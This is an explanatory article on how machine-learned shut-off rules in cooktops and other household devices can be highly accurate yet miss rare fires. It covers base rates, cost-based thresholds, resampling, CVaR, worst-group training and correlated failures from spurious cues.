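# Rare catastrophic failures of machine-learned decisions in household appliances

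## What "almost always right" means for a household device

The thermostat in an iron cuts the power at a temperature that an engineer chose and that another engineer can look up. Some newer devices instead use a learned decision rule. Their makers record safe and dangerous situations, then fit to those recordings a function that turns sensor readings into an action, such as cutting the power. Nobody wrote down the exact conditions under which the rule acts, and nobody can promise that it is right in every case. This matters little for most household purposes. A robot vacuum that mistakes a dark rug for a stairwell, for example, leaves some dust behind. It does matter when a device decides whether smoke means fire or whether a pan is about to ignite, because a rule can be right in nearly all of its decisions and still fail in many of the few where failure burns someone.

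*Sensors and Machine Learning Models to Prevent Cooktop Ignition* (Mensch, Hamins and colleagues, 2021) cites an estimated 172,900 home cooking fires and an average of 550 deaths a year in the United States between 2014 and 2018. Cooktops account for 87% of the deaths. The paper examines whether sensors could support a retrofit device that shuts off an unattended cooktop without interrupting normal cooking.

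### A cooktop that cuts its own power

Such a device has to predict the fire, because the switch is of little use once there are flames. *Finding the Signal from the Smoke* (Ngai, Fu and colleagues, 2022) reports that cooking oil gives off vapour and smoke above about 200 °C and ignites at roughly 410 °C, but a camera can detect hardly any smoke until two minutes before ignition. In the last 30 seconds, the pan is so hot that the oil will ignite even if the power is switched off. That leaves about a minute and a half in which a camera can detect smoke and the switch can still prevent a fire. *HomeLoop* (2026), a simulator for household robots and connected devices, uses similar physics. A pan's temperature follows the burner with a time constant of 250 seconds, so it takes about four minutes to get nearly two thirds of the way to its final value, and a pan that has ignited keeps burning after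 the burner is off.

The device starts from sensor readings. Ngai and colleagues used ordinary video. Researchers at the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) put 16 sensors in the exhaust duct of a mock kitchen and ran 60 experiments, 39 of which ended in ignition. NIST's *Machine Learning and Threshold Analysis of Sensor Data for Cooktop Fire Prevention* reports that the sensor for volatile organic compounds was the best predictor.

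The learned function then turns the readings into a score. In the video model, a neural network takes ten seconds of footage and produces two numbers that add up to one, for "Danger" and "Non-Danger". The device acts when the score is above a threshold. The video model picks the label with the larger number, which amounts to a threshold of one half, though other thresholds are possible.

The action can be mild or drastic. *Design of a Kitchen-Monitoring and Decision-Making System to Support AAL Applications* (Žarić, Radonjić and colleagues, 2021) describes a monitor for older people that only warns them or their carers. Stove guards on sale in Norway sound an alarm and then cut the stove's power if nobody reacts, according to Sikker Hverdag's *What you should know about stove guards*. A research stove for people with brain injuries, described in *Smart Assistive Technology for Cooking for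 People With Cognitive Impairments*, also gives a warning before shutting down.

A stove guard does not have to use a learned rule. The European standard for these devices, EN 50615, requires the guard to cut the power before a fire starts and not to interfere with cooking, but it does not prescribe how, according to the manufacturer Safera's guide *What is EN 50615 the stove guard standard in practice*. Safera advertises its Aurora model as using "advanced artificial intelligence" to predict what is happening on the cooker, but the description includes no error rate.

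A university laboratory in the Basque Country has documented its design more fully in *Cooktop Sensing Based on a YOLO Object Detection Algorithm* (Azurmendi, Zulueta and colleagues, 2023). The researchers trained an image-recognition network on about 7,700 photographs of a mock-up kitchen. The network labels what it finds in each frame, such as a pot with its lid on, a pan with oil in it, or a person. A program then infers the situation from the labels and sends a command to the cooktop over Bluetooth. The cooktop lowers the power when water boils, turns off a burner with nothing on it, and raises the heat when there is oil in a pan. Raising the heat is helpful if the cook is standing there, but could be dangerous if the cook has left the room.

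The Basque system shows that a learned rule can control a stove's heat, and that failures can occur after the rule has produced its output. It does not predict ignition, though Azurmendi and colleagues mention fire detection as a possible extension. When the program sent commands for several burners at once, the cooktop kept only the last one. The remedy was a queue in which each command waits for the user to accept it, so a shut-off command would do nothing in an empty kitchen.

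Azurmendi and colleagues judge accuracy above 98% sufficient for their application. Whether it is sufficient depends on what the remaining errors are, and describing them requires some terminology.

### Hazards, misses and false alarms

A hazard is a condition that will cause harm unless someone or something intervenes, such as a pan of oil on full heat with nobody in the room. A missed hazard is one the device fails to act on. It need not end in a fire, since the cook may come back in time, or a simple physical part such as the thermal fuse in a toaster may cut the current. A false alarm occurs when the device acts without a hazard, such as by cutting the power to a burner while a steak is cooking. Ordinary cooking makes it hard to avoid both kinds of error at once. *HomeLoop* sets its simulated smoke sensor so that frying trips it, because frying often sets off real smoke alarms.

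The base rate is how often a hazard occurs among all the occasions when the device makes a decision, and it varies. American fire departments dealt with an estimated 1,446 home cooking fires on Thanksgiving Day 2023, 388% more than the daily average, according to National Fire Protection Association figures in Security Sales & Integration's *NFPA* (2025). Some of that increase must come from more people cooking that day, which does not raise the rate per meal. Cooking several dishes at once and having a house full of guests probably do raise it.

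The US National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) defines safety risk as a function of how often a harm occurs and how severe it is. A rare house fire and frequent small burns can therefore carry comparable risk.

Last, the fleet is all the units in use that run the same learned rule. A household judges a stove by what happens in its own kitchen, but the manufacturer, the fire service and the regulator see the whole fleet.

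### One million cooktops

In an illustrative example with numbers chosen for easy arithmetic, a manufacturer has sold one million cooktops and each household uses its cooktop 400 times a year, which makes 400 million cooking sessions a year. If one session in 100,000 would lead to ignition without intervention, there would be 4,000 such sessions a year.

This comparison of three rules counts one decision per session. The first rule never intervenes. The second catches 99% of hazards and never raises a false alarm. The third also catches 99% of hazards, but it cuts the power by mistake in one of every 1,000 safe sessions.

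| Rule | Missed hazards a year | False alarms a year | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never intervenes | 4,000 | 0 | 99.999% |
| 1% miss rate, no false alarms | 40 | 0 | 99.99999% |
| 1% miss rate, 1 false alarm per 1,000 safe sessions | 40 | about 400,000 | about 99.9% |

The rule that never intervenes is no safety device at all, and it is right in 99.999% of sessions. It even scores higher than the third rule, which stops 3,960 of the 4,000 hazards. The formula shows why. Write *b* for the base rate, *m* for the miss rate (the share of hazards that the device misses) and *f* for the share of safe sessions with a false alarm. Then

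accuracy = 1 − [*b* × *m* + (1 − *b*) × *f*]

In calculating accuracy, the miss rate is multiplied by the base rate of hazards, here 0.00001. A device that misses every hazard is therefore only a thousandth of a percentage point less accurate than an otherwise identical device that catches them all, and accuracy depends almost entirely on the false-alarm rate.

Accuracy also depends on what counts as one decision. A device that scores the video once a second makes about 1,800 decisions in a half-hour session. If only the final minute before ignition counts as dangerous, the rule that never intervenes is now right 99.99997% of the time, but it still misses all 4,000 hazards. An accuracy figure on a box is hard to interpret unless the maker says what it counted as one decision.

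A single household can hardly tell a good rule from a bad one. At 400 sessions a year, it meets a hazard about once in 250 years, so most owners will never learn whether their device would have caught one. With a 1% miss rate, about one household in 2,500 will experience a missed hazard in ten years of use, which adds up to 400 missed hazards across the fleet.

The National Academies committee notes that 5% error counts as excellent on ImageNet, a standard test of image recognition, while the established methods for safety-critical software allow failure rates below one in a billion for critical subsystems. The cooktop with the 1% miss rate fails to act on a hazard in one session out of ten million, which looks close to the software figure mainly because hazards are rare. They occur in one session out of 100,000, and the learned rule misses one in 100 of them. In a kitchen where someone regularly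 forgets the stove, the same rule would fail in proportionally more sessions.

### The same gap in a real experiment

In measured data, too, a more accurate model can miss more dangerous clips. Ngai and colleagues tested several variants of their video model on 360 clips, half of them "Danger" and half "Non-Danger". One variant was 80.83% accurate and missed 60 of the 180 dangerous clips. Another was 79.72% accurate and missed 19, so choosing between them by accuracy would have meant about three times as many misses. When the team discarded the last 30 seconds before ignition, when cutting the power comes too late, the most accurate variant, at 77.22%, missed about 19% of the dangerous clips, and a variant at 75.00% missed about 8%.

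These figures are a poor guide to how often such a device would fail at home. The test clips came from about six fires, so many of the clips are nearly identical. Half of them showed dangerous sessions, whereas in a real kitchen perhaps one session in many thousands would be dangerous.

The label "Non-Danger" is also less reassuring than it sounds. All 30 experiments ended in ignition, and the "Non-Danger" clips show the same pans one to two minutes before they caught fire. Those pans were already hazards by the definition above, so a device would have been right to cut their power, even though that would count as a false alarm. The experiments could not show how the model would classify an ordinary steak. The NIST sensor study did include normal cooking and is the better guide on that point.

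### Safety as more than a low average

Replacing accuracy with the expected number of missed hazards, weighted by severity, would address only half of safety as Varshney (2016) defines it in *Engineering Safety in Machine Learning*. He defines safety as reducing or minimising both risk and epistemic uncertainty about harmful events. An unwanted outcome is a harm only if its cost exceeds some threshold, so a burnt pancake is not a safety matter. Risk is the expected cost of harm when the probabilities are known. Epistemic uncertainty is ignorance of the probabilities themselves, which more knowledge could in principle remove, though gathering it may be impractical. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) adds that epistemic uncertainty needs to be reduced only where costs are high enough to be harmful; elsewhere, reducing risk is enough.

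The example of the million cooktops has so far taken the 1% miss rate as given. Suppose instead that the manufacturer is 90% confident in that rate but sees a 10% chance that the true rate is 30%, because pans may smoke differently in customers' kitchens than in the laboratory. This worry is realistic, because only one of the 30 fires behind the video model was on a gas cooktop. The expected number of missed hazards is now 156 a year (0.9 × 40 + 0.1 × 1,200). But the manufacturer should not expect the number in any year to be close to 156, because all the units run the same rule and the fleet will miss either about 40 hazards or about 1,200. Selling more cooktops would not reduce this uncertainty. The manufacturer can reduce it only by finding out how the rule performs in customers' kitchens.

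Varshney acknowledges that some decision theorists reject the distinction and hold that probabilities can express all uncertainty. They could cite the calculation above as an example, but nobody measured the 10% it uses. For a household device, I would side with Varshney on practical grounds, because a guess about an untested kitchen and a frequency from a thousand trials should not go into the same average without a label.

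Varshney uses the definition to sort applications of machine learning into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing. Errors in these applications do serious harm, the system makes relatively few predictions, and the training data may not resemble the cases it will meet. Type B includes choosing the compression level of a video stream and deciding which news story goes at the top of a web page. Errors in these do little harm, and the operator can learn from billions of examples and test changes on live traffic. Ordinary training minimises the average loss (the mean penalty for errors over the training data), which is enough for Type B but not for Type A. Part of Varshney's reason is that averages are informative only over large numbers of cases, and a patient, or a household with one pan fire in a lifetime, is a single case.

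A self-switching cooktop has features of both types, but its power switch belongs with Type A on both severity and uncertainty. Its errors can kill, as in Type A, while the fleet makes hundreds of millions of decisions a year, as in Type B. That volume helps less than it seems to, because nearly all of those sessions are safe, and a manufacturer cannot explore the dangerous ones by trial and error in customers' homes the way a news site tests headlines. Varshney and Alemzadeh similarly argue that for machines that couple computation to physical parts, such as surgical robots and self-driving cars, the range of possible outcomes is so large that training examples cover very little of it.

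Functions of the same appliance may differ in how much accuracy they need. The cooktop that Azurmendi and colleagues built recommends which burner best fits a pan, and an average accuracy of 98% is enough for that because a wrong recommendation wastes only a little energy. But the same image-recognition network also supplies the labels used to switch burners off and turn up the heat under oil. For those functions, the average doesn't show which errors make up the remaining 2% or what was on the stove when they occurred.

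## How training for average accuracy tolerates rare severe errors

A developer who trains a learned rule runs into the same arithmetic as a buyer who judges one by its accuracy. The technical name for ordinary training is empirical risk minimisation. It starts from *n* recorded sessions, each with sensor readings *x* and a label *y* ("hazard" or "safe"), and from a loss function *L*, which assigns a penalty to each decision. A computer then searches a family of candidate rules for the rule *h* with the lowest average loss:

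average loss = (1/*n*) × [*L*(*h*(*x*₁), *y*₁) + *L*(*h*(*x*₂), *y*₂) + … + *L*(*h*(*x*ₙ), *y*ₙ)]

Varshney and Alemzadeh object that the usual loss functions measure an abstract distance between prediction and label, whereas safety depends on outcomes such as loss of life. If every wrong decision adds 1 to the total loss, missing the only fire in 100,000 recorded sessions raises the average by 0.00001, as much as needlessly interrupting the cooking of one steak. A rule that misses the fire but makes no other errors therefore has a lower average loss than one that catches the fire but interrupts two steaks, so training selects it.

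Learning algorithms can favor the common answer so strongly that they never flag a rare case. Elkan (2001) writes in *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* that when one class is much more common than the rest, C4.5, a widely used program for learning decision trees (learned sequences of simple tests), often removes every test and always gives the common answer. Intharah, Makjaroen and colleagues (2026) recount in *SMOTE 25 Years of Magic* that on one set of mammography data, always giving the more common answer was right in 97.68% of cases. A decision tree was right in about 97%, although only the tree could flag a rare case.

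Neural networks usually train on a smoother penalty, the logarithmic loss, which grows as the rule gives a lower probability to what happened. If a rule puts the chance of fire at 1 in 100,000 just before a fire, the penalty is about 11.5 instead of 1. Averaged over 100,000 sessions, that is still only about 0.0001. But minimising an average is not a mistake in itself, because with enough data and a flexible enough family of rules, the rule with the lowest average logarithmic loss gives the true probabilities.

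The medical statisticians van den Goorbergh, van Smeden and colleagues make a similar case in *The harm of class imbalance corrections for risk prediction models* (2022). They blame the trouble with rare outcomes on judging models by accuracy and acting only when the predicted probability reaches one half, and conclude that rarity is not a problem in itself. Their simulated training data, however, included about 25 or more rare cases. At one hazard in 100,000 sessions, a manufacturer would have to record 2.5 million sessions to collect 25.

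### A threshold that follows from the costs

Elkan separates the two jobs: training estimates a probability, and a calculation of costs then decides what to do. Let *p* be the probability of a hazard given the current readings, C_FA the cost of a false alarm and C_M the cost of a miss. Acting is a mistake only if there is no hazard, so its expected cost is (1 − *p*) × C_FA. Doing nothing has an expected cost of *p* × C_M. Acting is therefore cheaper when

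(1 − *p*) × C_FA < *p* × C_M

and solving for *p* gives the threshold:

*p* > C_FA / (C_FA + C_M)

If a false alarm and a missed hazard are equally bad, the device should cut the power when the probability of a hazard is at least one half, which Elkan identifies as the threshold implicit in standard learning algorithms. If a missed hazard is 10,000 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is 1/10,001, or about 0.0001, so the device should cut the power even when it is 99.98% likely that nothing is wrong.

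For the million cooktops, ranking the rules by the same costs reverses their ranking by accuracy. The rule that never intervenes costs 40 million a year in missed hazards. The rule that catches 99% of hazards but also raises false alarms costs about 800,000, a fiftieth as much, split evenly between misses and false alarms.

The formula gives correct decisions a cost of zero, which is not quite right, because cutting the power under a pan that is about to ignite still interrupts the cooking. Elkan warns that people often measure costs from inconsistent baselines. For instance, a well-known data set on German bank loans assigns a cost of 1 to refusing a good customer and 0 to refusing a bad one, though the bank's cash flow is the same either way. Assigning a cost of 1 to every cooktop shut-off, justified or not, changes the threshold from 1/10,001 to 1/10,000. The difference is trivial here,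 but it would matter for a device whose two errors cost about the same.

A device with a threshold of 0.0001 acts on much weaker evidence than one with a threshold of one half. In the example of the million cooktops, the base rate is 0.00001, so the device should act once its readings are about ten times as likely before a fire as in safe cooking. At a threshold of one half, they would have to be 100,000 times as likely. The lower threshold causes more false alarms. Van den Goorbergh and colleagues interpret a threshold of 0.1 as a willingness to accept nine unnecessary treatments for each necessary one. By the same reasoning, a threshold of 0.0001 means accepting about 10,000 interrupted meals for each hazard caught. That ratio applies to borderline sessions, and fewer meals are interrupted per hazard caught when the readings are clearer.

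The calculation works only if the probability is calibrated, meaning that it matches the observed frequency. The rule has to distinguish 0.0001 from 0.00001, and there is hardly any data to check whether it can. If a perfectly calibrated rule assigns a probability of 0.0001 to each of 10,000 sessions, those sessions will include one hazard on average, and none 37% of the time. If the true probability were three times as high, they would still include one hazard or none about 20% of the time. The NIST sensor study had 60 experiments in total. Some developers instead choose a threshold by trying several on held-out data, but that also requires recorded hazards.

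A learned rule's scores are not necessarily probabilities, even if they lie between 0 and 1 and add up to 1. *Decisions* (2025), a chapter of a university course, compares a neural network's scores with observed frequencies in one classification task. Scores between 0.75 and 1 corresponded to probabilities from 50% to 92%, and scores below 0.25 to probabilities from 0% to 50%.

The chapter also explains why a device with more than two possible actions needs a probability rather than a yes-or-no answer. In its example, a mild treatment shortens a patient's life by four years if the disease is present, an intensive treatment shortens it by four years if the disease is absent, and an intermediate treatment shortens it by one year either way. The intermediate treatment is best when the probability of disease is between 25% and 75%, so a doctor who hears only "yes" or "no" cannot tell when to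 choose it.

For a cooktop, the intermediate treatment might be a warning beep. Suppose a beep in a safe session incurs a loss of 0.1, and a beep during a hazard brings someone back to the stove nine times out of ten. With the losses used above, the device should beep when the probability of a hazard is between about 0.00001 and 0.0009 and cut the power above that. Both cut-offs are far below the range in which a yes-or-no classifier changes its answer.

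### Changing the mix of training examples

A developer can also leave the threshold at one half and change the training data. Elkan proves that this works if the developer multiplies the number of safe examples by C_FA / C_M, here 1/10,000. Undersampling does this by discarding safe examples, so a dataset with 100,000 safe sessions for every hazard would keep ten. Oversampling instead copies each hazard 10,000 times, and reweighting multiplies each hazard's loss by 10,000; in theory, both have the same effect as undersampling.

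The Synthetic Minority Over-sampling Technique (SMOTE) invents new hazards instead of copying old ones. It picks a recorded hazard *x*ᵢ, finds one of its nearest neighbours *x*ⱼ among the other hazards, and places a new example at a random point on the line between them:

*x*_new = *x*ᵢ + *λ* × (*x*ⱼ − *x*ᵢ), with *λ* drawn at random between 0 and 1

More than 34,000 works cite the method, according to Intharah and colleagues.

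All of these methods make hazards look more common than they are, which distorts the probabilities. If a rule is trained on equal numbers of hazards and safe sessions, a score of 0.9 means the odds of a hazard are nine to one. In a home where the real base rate is one in 100,000, the same readings imply odds of nine to 100,000, a probability of about 0.00009. That is just below the threshold, so the device should do nothing.

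Elkan gives a general formula for this conversion. A developer who balances the data and keeps the threshold at one half without applying the formula unintentionally sets how much worse a miss counts than a false alarm. The appliance then acts whenever the probability of the event in the home exceeds one in 100,000, as if a miss were 100,000 times as bad as a false alarm.

Van den Goorbergh and colleagues measured the effect in models that estimate whether an ovarian tumour is malignant, using data on 3,369 women, about 20% of whom had a malignant tumour. With the original data and a threshold of 0.5, a model detected 31% of the malignant tumours in the test set and correctly cleared 96% of the benign ones. Undersampling, oversampling and SMOTE raised detection to 69–75% but reduced the share of benign tumours correctly cleared to 74–78%. Lowering the threshold to 0.192 on the original data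 gave results in the same range.

These percentages mean that overall accuracy fell from about 82% to between 73% and 77%, while the number of missed cancers fell from about 97 of 140 to between 35 and 43. That is an improvement if a missed cancer is much worse than an unnecessary referral. But lowering the threshold achieved at least as much as altering the data, which also made the models greatly overestimate the risk. For doctors who would operate only at a predicted risk of 30% or more, following those models was worse than treating nobody.

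In *The Hidden Cost of Resampling*, Liu (2026) finds less damage from some of the methods. On five public data sets, the average gap between stated probability and observed frequency was 0.052 without correction, 0.058 with reweighting, 0.061 with SMOTE and 0.186 with undersampling. Recalibrating the SMOTE models on held-out data reduced their gap to 0.021. Undersampling did worst on the data set with 70 common cases for each rare one, where the gap grew from 0.008 to 0.395, largely because only about 50 training examples remained.

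None of this is precise enough for a cooktop. A gap of 0.008 is 80 times the threshold of 0.0001. Liu's measure is itself an average, and it puts all probabilities between 0 and 0.1 into one bin. A rule could output 0.00001 when the true probability is 0.001, and leave the power on when it should be cut. That error would change the measure by less than 0.001.

Elkan's conversion assumes that the hazards in the training data differ from real hazards only in number. Liu shows that the conversion fails for SMOTE, because interpolation also changes what the hazards look like. Intharah and colleagues cite a proof that SMOTE produces hardly any examples near the edge of the range of known cases. For a stove, that means many variations on typical fires and few unusual ones. A point halfway between a gas-burner fire and an electric-burner fire may not correspond to any possible fire.

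Some evidence also favours oversampling. In a comparison covering 104 data sets, it improved the ability of simple classifiers to rank rare cases above common ones. SMOTE raised the average score for decision trees from 0.812 to 0.881, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Intharah and colleagues report that the benefit mostly disappears with stronger learning methods, and in their own benchmark a tuned threshold without resampling balanced the two kinds of error better than SMOTE did. An appliance maker using a very cheap processor might be limited to a simple classifier and benefit somewhat from oversampling. Otherwise, Elkan's 2001 advice to train on the data as they are, then decide based on the probabilities and how serious each kind of error is, still looks right.

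### Scoring a rule by its worst sessions

Conditional value at risk (CVaR) is a common measure of tail risk: the average cost over the worst fraction *α* of sessions. It comes from finance, where Rockafellar and Uryasev, in *Optimization of conditional value-at-risk*, proposed choosing investment portfolios that minimise it. The general formula is

CVaR = the minimum over *t* of { *t* + (1/*α*) × E[max(cost − *t*, 0)] }

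where E is the expected value. The best *t* is the cost at which the worst fraction begins.

A cooktop could use either of two rules. Rule A makes an error with a loss of 1, such as a needless shut-off, in 2% of sessions and never makes a worse one. Rule B makes such errors in only 0.5% of sessions, but in another 0.001% it makes an error with a loss of 1,000. Rule A's average loss is 0.020 and Rule B's is 0.005 + 0.010 = 0.015, so ordinary training selects Rule B.

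Over the worst 0.01% of sessions, Rule A has an average loss of 1. Under Rule B, a tenth of those sessions have a loss of 1,000 and the rest have a loss of 1, so the average is 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1 = 100.9. With *t* = 1, the formula also gives 1 + (1/0.0001) × 0.00001 × 999 = 100.9.

| Measure | Rule A | Rule B | Better rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sessions with an error | 2% | 0.501% | B |
| Average cost | 0.020 | 0.015 | B |
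| Average over the worst 1% | 1 | 1.5 | A |
| Average over the worst 0.01% | 1 | 100.9 | A |

A common shortcut defines CVaR as the average of all costs at or above the cutoff. This gives the wrong value when many sessions have a cost equal to the cutoff. For example, Rule B's cutoff is 1, and sessions that cost at least 1 average only about 3.

Choosing Rule A lowers accuracy by 1.5 percentage points and raises the average cost by a third. In a fleet with 400 million sessions a year, that means six million more needless shut-offs and 4,000 fewer severe errors, or 1,500 shut-offs for each severe error avoided. If a severe error cost more than 1,500 times as much as a needless shut-off, Rule A would have the lower average cost. A manufacturer that assigns a realistic cost to a house fire may therefore not need CVaR to reject Rule B.

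CVaR is more useful when people disagree about that price, because trivial errors outside the worst fraction are not counted and so cannot outweigh a fire. But someone still has to choose *α*, and Rule B again scores better if the worst fraction is larger than 1.5% of sessions.

Using CVaR does not remove the need to estimate severity. *Boosted CVaR Classification* (Zhai, Dan and colleagues, 2021) shows that if every error is assigned a loss of 1, the CVaR of a rule that always gives the same answer to the same input is its error rate divided by *α*, capped at 1. The rule with the fewest errors then also has the lowest CVaR, so switching to CVaR does not change which rule is chosen. For a small enough *α*, every rule has a CVaR of 1, as *Criterion Collapse and Loss Distribution Control* (2024) also describes. Rules A and B would therefore tie over the worst 0.01% of sessions.

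Zhai and colleagues avoid this by choosing at random among several models. In their example, five models are each right 90% of the time, and at least four of the five are right on every input. A single model has a CVaR of 1 over the worst tenth of inputs, while a random choice among the five has a CVaR of 0.2 with the same average accuracy. On a stove, a device that always misses a certain type of fire would instead miss it at most a fifth of the time. The expected number of errors stays the same, though, whereas a majority vote would make no errors in this example.

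The larger difficulty is the shortage of data. In a record of 100,000 sessions, the worst 0.01% is ten sessions, and Rule B would make one severe error on average. Rule B's measured CVaR is 100.9 if the record contains one severe error and 200.8 if it contains two. About 37% of the time the record contains none, and Rule B's measured CVaR is 1, the same as Rule A's.

Mulumudi, Aminian and colleagues (2026) prove in *On the Generalization and Robustness in Conditional Value-at-Risk* that this instability is unavoidable when extreme losses are common enough. A single observation can then reverse the choice of rule, even if one rule is in fact clearly better. Their bound on the error of the CVaR estimate also grows in proportion to 1/*α*, which is 10,000 here.

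### Training for the worst group

Even if a developer weights missed hazards heavily, training still averages over the hazards. For example, only one of the video model's 30 fires was a gas fire, so a rule that missed every gas fire and caught all the others would still catch 29 of the 30, however heavily the developer weighted fires against steaks. More generally, Saria and Subbaswamy (2019) warn in *Tutorial* that a classifier can do very badly on an under-represented group while its overall accuracy stays high.

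Worst-group training, or group distributionally robust optimisation (Group DRO), tries to prevent this. The developer sorts the training examples into groups, such as fires on gas, on electric coils and on induction hobs. If *L*_g is the average loss in group *g*, training looks for the rule that minimises the largest of these averages:

minimise over *h*: the maximum over *g* of *L*_g(*h*)

The computer repeatedly increases the weight of whichever groups currently have high losses. This is equivalent to requiring the rule to do as well as possible under the least favourable mixture of the groups. The method suits a manufacturer that knows its laboratory had mostly electric cooktops but does not know how many of its customers cook with gas. *Learning Across Heterogeneous Feature Spaces with Group Robustness* (2026) uses it for a similar reason in medicine. The paper groups patients by the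 combination of tests they had, and doctors may order other combinations in future.

Oren and colleagues used the method in 2019 to make language models less dependent on the mix of topics in their training text. In 2020 Sagawa and colleagues applied it to image recognition with Waterbirds, a set of composite photographs in which most water birds appear in front of water and most land birds in front of land. A network can do well on average by relying on the background, but fail on the few water birds that appear in front of land.

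Worst-group training improved results on the worst group of new images, but the experiments also showed that a large network can memorise its training set until its loss is zero in every group. At that point, the method has nothing left to improve on the training data.

Work from 2025 and 2026 still relies on the method and has not removed its limits. *Group Distributionally Robust Machine Learning under Group Level Distributional Uncertainty* (2025) uses it to shift training away from the environments that dominate the data and towards those where the model performs worst. *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans* (2026) cautions that low training loss on a small group does not guarantee accuracy on new examples from that group, and that the resulting model can be as biased as one trained the ordinary way. A network with only one gas fire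 to learn from, for example, might memorise the pan. The study also notes that the method needs a group label for every example, and often nobody has recorded one.

According to *Robust Domain-Mixture Scheduling for Multi-Teacher On-Policy Distillation* (2026), outliers tend to dominate the worst case, so a variant called DORO discards a fraction of the examples with the highest loss. That makes sense if those examples are mislabelled, but in a set of kitchen recordings, the example with the highest loss could be the only recording of a gas fire, and DORO would discard it too.

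The loss in average accuracy from worst-group training depends on how large the groups are and how far their needs conflict. Suppose 90% of fires are on electric cooktops and 10% on gas. One rule misses 1% of the electric fires and 30% of the gas fires, or 3.9% overall. Another misses 4% and 6%, or 4.2% overall. Worst-group training selects the second rule. In a fleet with 4,000 fires a year, that rule misses 96 fewer gas fires but 108 more electric fires, a net increase of 12. Whether this is an improvement is partly a question of fairness, because more fires are missed in total.

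### Hazards that nobody recorded

All of these methods work by counting some recorded sessions more heavily than others. If no training session included a plastic kettle left on a hot burner, that hazard has zero weight in the training data, however large the multiplier. SMOTE interpolates only between recorded hazards, CVaR is computed over the worst recorded sessions, and worst-group training has no group that includes the kettle.

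In their definition of distributionally robust optimisation, Zhai and colleagues explicitly limit the worst case to alternative distributions that give zero probability to any event with zero probability in the original distribution. The worst case in these methods is therefore the worst reweighting of known situations, which may be much milder than the worst thing that can happen in a kitchen.

The cost-based threshold does not solve the problem either, because it needs a probability and the rule has no relevant data to estimate one from. Varshney and Alemzadeh point out that, where data are absent, a learned rule's output depends entirely on its inductive bias, the assumptions built into the family of candidate rules. The rule might treat the kettle like a pan of oil or like a pot of soup, and a high confidence score would not show that the choice was correct. They recommend sending such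 unfamiliar cases to a person, but nobody is there to decide when a stove is unattended.

Recording more kinds of hazard helps. Saria and Subbaswamy suggest collecting more representative data and grouping similar examples to find the regions where data are thin. Grouping could show that gas fires are scarce in the recordings, but it would not show that kettles are missing unless someone thought to look for them.

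## Why the rare failures are not random

*Planning for Mistakes*, a textbook chapter on building software around learned models, warns that it is dangerous to treat a learned rule's mistakes as random, which is tempting when developers report accuracy as a percentage. It gives a train's steel axle as an example of random failure. Engineers can estimate from age and corrosion how likely an axle is to break. Because whether one axle breaks has little to do with whether another does, they can also calculate how much safety a spare part adds. Software fails on the particular inputs that trigger a bug rather than from wear, and every copy of the program fails on the same inputs.

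Most learned rules involve no chance once training is over. The same readings always produce the same score and the same decision, and chance enters only through what happens in the kitchen. Write *P*(*x*) for how often the readings *x* occur, and let fail(*x*) be 1 if the rule gets those readings wrong and 0 if it gets them right. Then

failure rate = the sum over all *x* of *P*(*x*) × fail(*x*)

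Burton (2022), in *A causal model of safety assurance for machine learning*, uses a sum of this kind to define when a learned system is acceptably safe. For a learned rule, fail(*x*) is 0 for most readings and 1 for the rest, whereas for a relay that sticks at random it would be a small probability, about the same for every *x*.

Suppose 10,000 households each have a resident who leaves the same pan on the same burner ten times. A relay that sticks one time in 100 causes about 1,000 misses, spread over about 956 households. A learned rule that fails only on a type of pan found in 1% of households also causes 1,000 misses, but all in 100 households, ten in each. Both devices miss 1% of the time. Real readings never repeat exactly, so a real device would fall between these extremes.

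For the same reason, checking the same pan again helps less than it seems to. The most accurate variant of Ngai and colleagues' video model missed about 19% of the dangerous clips that still left time to act. If those misses were independent, the chance of missing three clips in a row would be 0.19³, or about 0.7%. But the test clips came from about six fires, so a model that missed every clip of one fire and caught all the others would have a similar miss rate, about 17%. It would never detect that one fire, however many clips it analysed.

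Burton calls a lasting weakness in a learned model an "insufficiency" and an input that exposes it a "triggering condition". He notes that the usual methods for safe software are meant to find faults such as division by zero, and are poorly suited to a program that runs as intended but gives the wrong answer because its training data were inadequate.

### Incidental cues

A learned rule uses any patterns in the recordings that help predict the label, whether or not they are related to the cause. *Planning for Mistakes* gives the example of image-recognition models that label dogs in snow as wolves and fail to recognise cows on a beach, because the training photographs usually showed each animal against a typical background.

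A fire laboratory could create the same problem by accident. If its staff burn oil only in a black cast-iron pan and cook ordinary meals in steel ones, the pan's colour predicts every fire in the recordings. Nothing in the training favours smoke over colour as a cue. If the model learns to rely on colour, it might give smoking oil a low score every time in a home with steel pans.

Recording real households instead of a laboratory brings other problems. The textbook chapter describes early chess programs that reportedly learned to sacrifice the queen because grandmasters often did so in games they won. The programs had cause and effect backwards. In a kitchen, people turn on the extractor fan because a pan is smoking, so a rule trained on their recordings could come to treat a running fan as a sign of danger. Nobody turns on the fan in an empty kitchen, so the rule would underestimate the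 danger from an unattended pan, which is the hazard the device is meant to catch.

People also prevent many of the fires that a developer would want data on. If a cook takes a smoking pan off the heat, the session ends safely and may be labeled "safe", even if the oil would have ignited a minute later. The chapter calls this a missing counterfactual, meaning that the data do not show what would have happened if the cook had done something else. A rule trained on many such sessions could learn that heavy smoke is usually harmless, even though those sessions ended safely only because someone intervened.

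### People and objects rare in the training data

The chapter's main example of a misleading average is an obstacle detector for a driverless train that is 99.99% accurate on average but consistently fails to detect wheelchair users. This can happen if one in 10,000 of the people it has to detect uses a wheelchair, and it misses all of them and nobody else. In that case, a passenger who reads the average as a one-in-10,000 risk of being missed is wrong, because the risk is 100% for wheelchair users and zero for everyone else.

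Kitchen devices that look for people could fail in the same way. A stove guard might allow longer cooking when its camera detects someone at the stove, but its developer might have trained it only on standing adults. It would then cut the power in the middle of every meal for a cook in a wheelchair who is partly hidden by the counter. A home robot that stops for people in its way could instead miss a hazard. If everyone in its training images was upright, it might not stop for a crawling toddler. The chapter makes a similar point about a train's detector that recognises adults but fails on children and unicyclists because its training data contained neither.

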